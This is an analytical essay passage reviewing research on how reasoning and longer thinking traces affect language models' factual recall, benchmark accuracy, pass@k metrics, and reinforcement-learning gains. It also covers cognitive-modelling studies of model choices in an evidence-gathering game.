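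The claims also use different metrics. The claim about facts is based on pass@k, which gives much more credit for rare successes. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, extra computation raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80% on ten questions, and recalled facts raise it from 0% to 5% on another twenty.

| Source of the gain | Gain in single-answer accuracy (points) | Gain in pass@100 (points) |
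|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Recalled facts | 1.0 | 19.9 |

Computation accounts for six-sevenths of the gain by the first metric. It accounts for none of the gain by the second, because a model with a 20% chance of success per try was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 tries.

Gekhman and colleagues' summary measure leans even further towards rare successes. If g_k is the relative gain in pass@k over thinking off, the measure is

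Ω = Σ (k = 1 to 100) k · g_k ÷ Σ (k = 1 to 100) k

Ω gives a single answer 1/5,050 of the weight and gives values of k above 70 just over half. The peak near 2,048 tokens was also measured with Ω, so the best length may be different when the model gives only one answer.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k comes to measure only how many questions the model has any chance of answering. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because larger ones reward repeated guessing. On a question about a year, 100 varied guesses could cover most of the plausible answers. The question would also count as solved if the grader wrongly accepted just one of those guesses. Pass@k is still the better measure of whether a model can produce the correct answer at all, but single-answer accuracy is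 closer to what a user sees.

### False facts in the trace

If recalled facts help, false ones might reduce accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a web search, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the others. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

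Obscure questions may lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces with and without false facts within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the traces without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would mean no difference.

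A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that the questions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each question has ten clean traces. The variance of the true rates is 1/12, and sampling error adds 1/60 on average, so an ordinary fitted line would have a slope of

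(1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/60) ≈ 0.83

With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.96, so noise may explain only part of the gap. The average difference between the two success rates would be a better measure.

Even if the gap within questions is real, a bad start could cause both the false facts and the wrong answer. Planting one false fact in a trace that has none would directly test whether false facts cause wrong answers.

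Selecting traces can be useful whatever the cause. Keeping only traces with correct facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of each improvement came from requiring only that the trace contain facts, correct or not.

### Sampling, inference or recall?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same gain by first checking whether a model had stored the fact. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it, without thinking, after reading the passage that led up to it in the article. They counted it as known if the model also reliably answered four questions about it, two in each direction, such as who played bass in a band and which band a given bassist helped to form.

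GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them, but with thinking only 11 to 12%. Calderon and colleagues considered three accounts of this improvement:

| Account | How thinking would help | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Answers vary more, so one of them is more likely to be right | More questions answered correctly at least once, but not reliably |
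| Inference | The model works out the answer from other facts | Gains even on facts that the model has not encoded |
| Recall | The model reaches a fact it has stored | Reliable gains, mostly on encoded facts |

To test the sampling account, researchers drew eight answers per question and estimated how often a new set of eight would contain at least a given number of right answers. A model that got two of eight right would have a 90% chance of at least one right answer in the next eight, but almost no chance of seven. In six models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking increased the number of questions the model got right in almost every attempt, which more varied answers can't explain.

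The result was different for three Gemma 3 models, which had not been trained to think and reasoned only because they were prompted to. With reasoning, they were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer, as the sampling account predicts. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved modestly on both measures. Training to think may therefore matter, though these models differ in many other ways too.

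Inference is harder to rule out. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues concede that inference could also produce this pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They prefer the recall account because each question needs only one step. The recovery rate for facts that were not encoded is also imprecise in the strongest models, because there are only about 40 to 110 such facts.

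Their test for encoding closely resembles factual priming. In both, the model reads related information and then answers without thinking. Facts therefore count as encoded when related context can bring them out, so a trace that supplies such context should recover them. This connects the two studies, but a model could also work out the answer from clues in the passage.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. A model that had learned facts from ordinary sentences scored 0% when asked for them in a list format. Copying in one internal state from a sentence-style request raised accuracy to 96.3%. The same state also worked for other facts, so it can't have contained the answer.

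### Could the facts give the answer away?

Gekhman and colleagues' filter removed statements that tied the answer to the question, but kept other mentions of the answer. If the trace had stated facts about several candidate answers, the right one might still be on the list, and the model would only have to pick it. They tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped clearly more than dummy text. They ran this check only with thinking off, so leaked answers could still have contributed to the EntityQuestions result, in which the model did as well with the list of facts as with a full trace.

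Even the stricter filter could miss a useful fragment of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began 16 open models' replies with only the first token of the correct answer. When the answer was two or more tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. In a question about someone's spouse, a fact that names the couple's child might similarly supply the surname, although a word in a list of facts influences the answer much less than a token at the start of the reply.

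Sok and colleagues also found support for the recall account. When the models had assigned equal probability to a correct opening and a wrong one of the same type, they continued the correct one more confidently. They seem to have recognised answers that they could not produce unaided.

The dummy facts also don't test whether the facts need to be relevant. The version used with thinking off repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context", which differs from the real list in topic as well as information. A list of true facts about another question would test relevance. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) includes a similar control for questions about supplied documents, using a trace of equal length from another question. It also separates the last line of each trace from the rest. Using the last line alone gave scores within 2.0 points of the full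 trace, and removing it lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Splitting recall traces the same way would show how much they contribute before the model states its answer.

### Beyond one model

Thinking also helps models other than Gemini. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared ordinary thinking with an empty thinking block on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Thinking raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.9 points. The traces from gpt-oss-20b averaged 94 tokens, so a large gain in recall doesn't require thousands of tokens.

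It is less clear whether the mechanisms apply to other models. Gekhman and colleagues tested facts and dummy text only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may benefit from longer thinking more than most models do. When Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking on SimpleQA-Verified, it was the only model whose accuracy rose consistently. Gemini models also extracted the facts, checked them and graded the answers, so the same mistakes could affect all three steps.

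Filler does help other models with factual questions that take two steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt found that counting to 300 raised accuracy on these questions from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Claude Opus 4. The questions require combining facts as well as recalling them, so the result doesn't show that filler would help with a single fact.

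Models can also learn to recall more without writing anything first. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions directly, and kept the facts in the test questions out of the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. After training, models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the questions they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues call effectively unreachable, after 100 attempts without thinking, may therefore only be rare.

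## Comparing trained models with their predecessors

A developer can measure what reasoning training adds by training two copies of a base model, one with reinforcement learning and one without, and testing both at a range of trace lengths. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. They can compare a reasoning model with its probable predecessor, but the newer model has different weights as well as longer traces, so they need further assumptions to estimate how much each difference contributes to the gain.

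### Converting the gain into training compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how much more pre-training (the initial training on predicting text) an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for a family of models. They then used the curve in reverse, to find the compute at which an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score:

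compute-equivalent gain = compute needed for that score ÷ compute spent on the ordinary model

The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 for GPT-4o and o1 at high effort. Estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They also varied by benchmark. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond.

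Because users could turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, Ho and Berg could also split its gain. They assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from training, and the further gain from turning thinking on comes from longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

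However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with thinking off, so some of the half credited to training must reflect longer visible reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledged this and called the estimates highly uncertain. The fitted curve may also be too steep, because later models in a family benefit from better training methods as well as more compute. If so, it understates the compute an ordinary model would need, and therefore the gain.

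### Measuring the gain at a fixed length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the same data with token counts included. Each thinking budget of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives one point, with its average number of output tokens and its accuracy. The points lay close to a straight line when he plotted tokens on a logarithmic scale:

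expected accuracy = a + b · log(tokens)

Ord used this line to estimate the accuracy Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reach with as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. He then subtracted the older model's actual score to estimate how much training adds at a fixed number of tokens. He attributes the rest of the gain to inference scaling, meaning more computation spent on each answer.

On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the older model fell 6 points below the line. Traces up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so inference scaling accounted for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%.

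| Benchmark | Training at a fixed length (points) | Longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares differ from Ho and Berg's even split partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote extra tokens with thinking off. A thirtyfold increase in tokens is about 4.9 doublings, so each doubling added about 5.7 points on MATH. Writing two to three times as many tokens would then add 6 to 9 points, which Ord attributes to longer reasoning and Ho and Berg attribute to training. They also measure the gain differently, since Ord divides percentage points and Ho and Berg divide a multiple of training compute.

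### What the split assumes

Anthropic has not confirmed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from this version of 3.5. Ord argues that any other improvements in the newer model would strengthen his conclusion, because they would make the training boost look larger than it was. This holds for an improvement that helps equally at every trace length, such as answers that are easier for a grader to read. But an improvement that mainly helped in long traces would make the line steeper, and Ord's method would count its effect as inference scaling.

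The line also can't stay straight indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord notes that assuming a straight line exaggerates the AIME result, but says the training boost remains much smaller with any S-shaped curve. The estimate of the boost depends more on the other end of the line, where responses are short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortest responses were still two to three times as long as its predecessor's on average, so the method has to extend the line beyond the data. If the extended line were off by up to 5 points in either direction, longer reasoning's share of the improvement on MATH could be anywhere from 68% to 97%.

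A harder problem is that the two factors interact. As Ord says, training is what taught the model to make productive use of such long traces. The data don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much as usual. If that would have raised its score by x points, the split depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Credited to longer traces (points) | Credited to training (points) |
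|---|---|---|
| Train, then lengthen the traces | 28 | 6 |
| Lengthen the traces, then train | x | 34 − x |

If the older model would have gained nothing from writing more, the second order attributes all 34 points to training. The 82% is therefore the share of the gain that users get only with longer answers. It doesn't mean that training was responsible for only 18% of the gain.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that models also use more tokens because they now take on larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. It proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. If the model's bill rises from $1 to $10 while the job grows from $100 to $1,000 of human work, the fraction stays at 1%, and Redwood would not call this inference scaling. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was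 of this kind, though its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

This is a reasonable objection to the broader worry that AI progress depends on increasingly expensive answers. But it doesn't explain the MATH result, because both Claude models answered the same questions and the newer one used up to 30 times as many tokens.

### Giving the base model more attempts

With open-weight models, researchers can get closer to the missing measurement by letting the base model try each problem many times. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should eventually find them too. For a problem with a success rate of p per try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an invented example with 100 problems, training makes a model reliable on 60 of them but removes any chance of solving the other 40:

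| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 5% chance on every problem | 5% | 99.9% |
| Trained model, 90% on 60 problems and 0% on 40 | 54% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less extreme version of this crossing on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models trained with RLVR did better on a single try, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could solve.

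Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR sharpens abilities the base model already has. As further evidence, they measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | earlier text))

Here T is the number of tokens, and a lower perplexity means a more probable response. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's more typical responses.

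However, perplexity is an average, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 500-token response a probability of one in a million, the response's perplexity is only 2.8% higher than if the model had been certain of that token. The base model would almost never produce that token, yet the response's perplexity would look ordinary. Researchers who can change a model's internal values can test more directly by steering the base model and seeing whether it then performs like the trained one.

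### Solving or guessing?

A model that tries hundreds of times can also be right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which the untrained model reached a perfect pass@k within 8,192 tries. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve a given problem within 128 tries 98.7% of the time.

Its alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its tries. On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, the starting model covered 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2, and 22.7% after training with a common RLVR algorithm. At τ = 0.8, coverage rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. Training clearly made the model more reliable, but the sharpening account predicts this too. A threshold of 0.2 also doesn't count problems that the starting model solves one time in twenty, so the results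 can't show whether training made a problem solvable for the first time.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The crossing also appeared on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

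In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe and had a smaller reasoning model judge each trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

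Guessing could matter a good deal at 1,024 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. At 128 tries the chance is only 12%, so luck is a weaker explanation for early crossings. Wen and colleagues also found no clear advantage for the trained model on MATH-500 or another competition set, and no improvement on Minerva. The judge, itself a reasoning model, may also have been more lenient towards traces written in a style like its own. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but a larger comparison with human graders who didn't know which model had written each trace would be more convincing.

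### Why success over many tries can fall

Later work suggests that pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 for that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

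During the same training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a 0.2% chance of success per try will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

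Every attempt in those updates was wrong, so the model never received a reward for a correct solution. It learned only to avoid the failures it had sampled, which left more probability for other attempts. This made the model better at finding solutions, but the training probably didn't teach it a new method.

Chen and colleagues then built a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. The trained model's pass@256 was 10 points above the base model's on the 2025 AIME, or three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, the difference was between 0 and 0.4 points, so there the method mainly kept pass@256 from falling.

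*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, and training may settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a right one. But pass@k doesn't always fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Its accuracy on one try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success rate within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They regard this as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough tries.

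*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, its method has a teacher guide the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit. This brings in outside information, much like distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

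The difference between sharpening and new ability may also be smaller than the debate implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that a problem takes 40 steps and training raises the reliability of each from 70% to 95%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but its chance of solving the problem on one try rises from 0.70^40, or less than one in a million, to 0.95^40, or about 13%. The base model would have only about a 0.02% chance of solving it even once in 256 tries. One could call this improvement a new ability based on pass@256, or sharpening based on the reliability of individual steps.

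### Students trained with and without reasoning

Outsiders can avoid guessing which model another was trained from by training both models themselves. For *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-235B answer the same questions with thinking on and off, producing 1.6 million pairs of responses. They used these to train matched pairs of student models from five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students in each pair shared a base model, a teacher and a set of questions, but only one learned from reasoning traces. A language model graded the answers, so students were less likely to lose marks for an unusual format.

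After training on general questions, reasoning student models with three billion parameters matched or nearly matched ordinary student models with 14 billion parameters on open-ended questions and multiple-choice mathematics. Gains from reasoning were smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, and ordinary student models remained competitive below 1.5 billion parameters.

On open-ended questions, reasoning increased the computation a student used per answer about sevenfold. A 14-billion-parameter model needs nearly five times as much computation per token as a three-billion one, so the three-billion reasoning student used roughly one and a half times as much per answer as the 14-billion ordinary one. Boizard and colleagues found that using a larger ordinary student was always a computationally efficient way to raise accuracy. Reasoning became competitive in efficiency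 mainly above seven billion parameters, where the ordinary students' scores began to level off.

This study makes clear which model came first, but the reasoning students still differed from the ordinary students in both training and testing. They learned from longer and perhaps more accurate responses, and they wrote longer responses in the test. The ordinary students may have learned some reasoning as well, since Qwen3 models often still reason when thinking is turned off. Making the reasoning students answer immediately would show how much of their advantage came from what they learned in training.

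### One long trace or a vote at the same cost

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, even though the base model may not be able to identify that answer, whereas a vote requires the correct answer to be the most common one. Comparing a vote over short answers with one long trace that uses the same total number of tokens tests whether the extra tokens help more in a single chain of reasoning than in separate attempts.

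*Reasoning Cache* (2026) ran this comparison on a set of olympiad problems, using a decoding method in which the model alternates between reasoning and summarising its progress. A vote over 16 runs of 16,000 tokens did significantly worse than a single run of 256,000 tokens. This is good evidence that later reasoning can build on earlier work in a way that separate attempts can't. But the model had been trained for this kind of long run, so the comparison favoured the long run. When Ghosal and colleagues instead forced models to continue by adding "Wait", separate attempts did better.

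The result also depends on how one combines the attempts. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) started several traces, stopped once the shortest few had finished and voted among those. For the same number of thinking tokens, voting among the three shortest traces beat an ordinary majority vote. A long trace that loses to an ordinary majority vote might therefore lose by more to a vote among the shortest traces.

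The same test would help with the missing entry in Ord's data. One could sample Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times on each MATH problem and take the most common answer. If this closed most of the 34-point gap, we could conclude that extra tokens are valuable even without reasoning training. If it closed very little, x would remain unknown, because the older model might still have gained from a single longer trace.

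## Reading mechanisms from error patterns

Two equally accurate models can make different mistakes, and those mistakes may show more about how each one works. Suppose one player in a guessing game forgets early clues, while another remembers everything but sometimes answers at random. Both might win 60% of their games, but the first would lose mostly when the early clues mattered. Psychologists use such differences to study people. They fit an explicit model of the process to people's choices and use it to investigate the algorithm behind those choices, as Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The risk, which Townsend identified with response times, is that different processes can produce the same data.

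### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to reasoning models with a simple game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round, and only the final answer scores. 46 people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

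Each red multiplies a button's relative odds of being the biased one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. In one game, A showed three reds and one green, C showed five reds and two greens, and B and D each showed one red and one green. The relative odds are 1.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 1.17 for A, 1.8⁵ × 0.2² ≈ 0.76 for C and 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 each for B and D, so A has a 44% chance of being the biased button and C has 29%. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b mentioned only that C had come up red twice, and answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results and answered A, which was correct.

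An ideal player would win 67.8% of games on average. To find out where a real player falls short, Guiomar and colleagues kept the player's presses but replaced the final answer with the best one given the results:

sampling loss = ideal player's success − success with the player's presses and the best final answer

inference loss = success with the player's presses and the best final answer − player's actual success

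| Player | Sampling loss, low → high effort (points) | Inference loss, low → high effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |

Across eight models, high effort reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0. Guiomar and colleagues concluded that reasoning mainly helps models use evidence and helps them less with gathering it.

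Part of this difference arises because the models had less to gain from better sampling. At low effort, inference loss averaged about 14 points and sampling loss about 8, so high effort removed nearly 80% of the first and less than 40% of the second. Poor sampling also lowers success only slightly in this game. GPT-5 at low effort lost only 7.3 points by pressing buttons almost regardless of the evidence. The probability that the chosen button was the biased one, given the results so far, is a more direct measure. High effort raised it by 18 points for presses and 21 points for final answers. Reasoning therefore changed the models' presses almost as much as their answers, even though the change in presses improved their success much less.

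This also weakens an argument against the computation explanation. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Guiomar and colleagues point out that the presses got more tokens but benefited less. This difference would be stronger evidence if better presses could have raised success as much as better answers could.

### Memory and choice

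The fitted model describes several ways in which a player can depart from ideal play. A memory parameter, β, is 0 when all results count equally. If β is positive, old results fade, and if it is negative, early results outweigh later ones. A second parameter, κ, describes how reliably the player names the most likely button. With perfect memory and no favourite letter, the chance of naming button k is

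P(k) = p_k^κ ÷ Σ p_j^κ

where p_k is the probability, given the results, that k is the biased button. A player with κ = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high κ nearly always names the most likely button. Other parameters cover how strongly evidence guides the presses, preferences for particular letters, repeated presses and attempts to press unavailable buttons.

GPT-5's κ rose from 0.67 at low effort to 2.06 at high effort, which would raise its chance of naming A in the game above from 38% to 63%. Its memory was nearly perfect at both settings. For gpt-oss-20b, κ rose from 0.25 to 1.60 and β went from −2.34 to −0.05. A β of −2.34 means the second result counts a tenth as much as the first, which fits a low-effort answer based on C's first two reds. For people, κ was 1.71 and β was 0.08.

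Across the language models, κ accounted for 63% of the variance in inference loss. However, κ absorbs any error in the final answer that the other parameters don't cover, so a model that sometimes miscounts the reds would also get a low κ. The increase in κ with effort could therefore come from better counting as well as from more decisive use of a correct count.

### Would another model fit as well?

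For all 38 sets of choices, the fitted model predicted new games better than a baseline that used only how often the player chose each button. Guiomar and colleagues also simulated games from the fits. Across players, the simulated and real inference losses had a correlation of 0.95, and the sampling losses had a correlation of 0.75.

The simulations are better evidence than the comparison with the baseline, since the baseline ignores the colours. A model can do best in a comparison of fits and still not reproduce the behaviour when simulated. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), the model that did best for two groups of players in a strategic game drifted towards working more often in simulation, although the real players hardly ever worked.

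In its high-effort trace, gpt-oss-20b mainly compared the buttons' shares of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, instead of calculating the probability that each button was biased. This suggests a rival explanation that Guiomar and colleagues could have tested. The two rules give the same answer in that game, but they would differ if one button had shown red on its only press and another had shown nine reds in ten presses. The first would have the higher share, but the second would be about 22 times as likely to be biased.

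Parameters can also trade off against one another. The three language-model fits in which early results dominated most also had the highest values for how strongly evidence guided the presses. This may be a real pattern, or the fit may need a larger multiplier to produce the same presses when a player's memory holds little beyond the first result. Guiomar and colleagues recovered known parameters from simulated choices, but warn that β is hard to estimate for players who answer almost at random.

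Even a parameter that researchers estimate well may not correspond to a separate process. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to choices in slot-machine games and found that more thinking generally made language models explore uncertain options more and choose less randomly. They then fitted the same statistical model to three standard algorithms. The results suggested that all three had a preference for repeating their last choice, although none contains such a rule. The algorithms repeat a choice because the option that looked best last time usually still does.

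Other data can help rule out some explanations. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, searched for models of how people choose between risky options. Adding what people said while choosing changed the type of model found for 69.4% of participants.

### Predicting activations from choices

Guiomar and colleagues also tested their fits against a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations at the end of its trace in each round of 50 games per effort level, and averaged them for each choice. They then followed one game, apparently the one above, in which the evidence switches from C to A around round 11. The fits predicted that the model would follow the switch at high effort and stay with C at low effort.

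The activations matched this prediction. At high effort, they were closest to C's pattern until round 12, then briefly to B's, and to A's from round 14 on. At low effort, they stayed closest to C's.

This evidence is correlational and comes from only one game. The last few tokens of a trace may also name the button the model is about to press, so the activations could reflect the coming press rather than a belief about which button is biased. B was the only button available in round 13, which might explain the brief move to B.

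### Behaviours that become more common

Researchers who can read the traces can also look for behaviours that go with right and wrong answers. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues compared models trained to think with similar models that were not. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models, and GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each trace contained. For each behaviour they calculated

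lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

| Behaviour | Traces from thinking models | Traces from other models | Lift, text-only models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | 66% on MATH-500 | 68% on MATH-500 | +79.6 |

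The first three behaviours were much more common in thinking models than in non-thinking ones, but they predicted success far less well than the fourth, which was about equally common in both.

The lift of 79.6 points is suspiciously large. Traces with well-matched confidence were right 99.6% of the time, but GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have judged confidence to be justified partly because the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o rarely labelled lucky guesses as having well-matched confidence. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two labels aren't independent.

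Difficulty also matters, because a model corrects itself more on hard questions. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a small Qwen3 thinking model. Among traces for the same question, self-correction was associated with a gain of 27 points, close to the 31 points for well-matched confidence. The gains were only 5 points for testing hypotheses and 1 point for admitting uncertainty. The mismatch between the behaviours that training amplifies and those that predict success therefore holds for testing hypotheses and admitting uncertainty, but much less clearly for self-correction.

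These figures don't show that any behaviour causes success, because a trace that is going well may produce both justified confidence and a right answer. Changing the behaviour is a better test. When Nyandwi and colleagues told the model to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. A prompt that encouraged justified confidence, suitable domain knowledge and attention to missing information raised accuracy to 90.6%. Each prompt changed several behaviours at once, so the results don't show which one mattered.

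### Recovering from mistakes

Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that thinking models often succeed by recovering from errors. They measured how often a model still reached the right answer when its trace contained at least one failure, such as an invalid inference. On MATH-500, thinking models did so 40.8% of the time and non-thinking models 17.8%. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, both groups recovered at about the same rate, and thinking models did better because they made fewer logical errors.

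On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the models not trained to think recovered more often than those that were (24.5% of the time compared with 11.1%) and scored higher overall. They took more shortcuts, which often worked.

However, the list of failures includes shortcuts and lucky guesses. A lucky guess is by definition a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, so every one counts as a recovery. This could explain part of the result on LogiQA2, which is multiple choice. Counting only traces in which the model later fixed a specific error would measure recovery more directly.

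Studies that compare the first and last answers within a trace find less recovery. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to locate every candidate answer in traces from eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the reasoning between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first ones. But this measure misses any error that a model corrects before its first answer.

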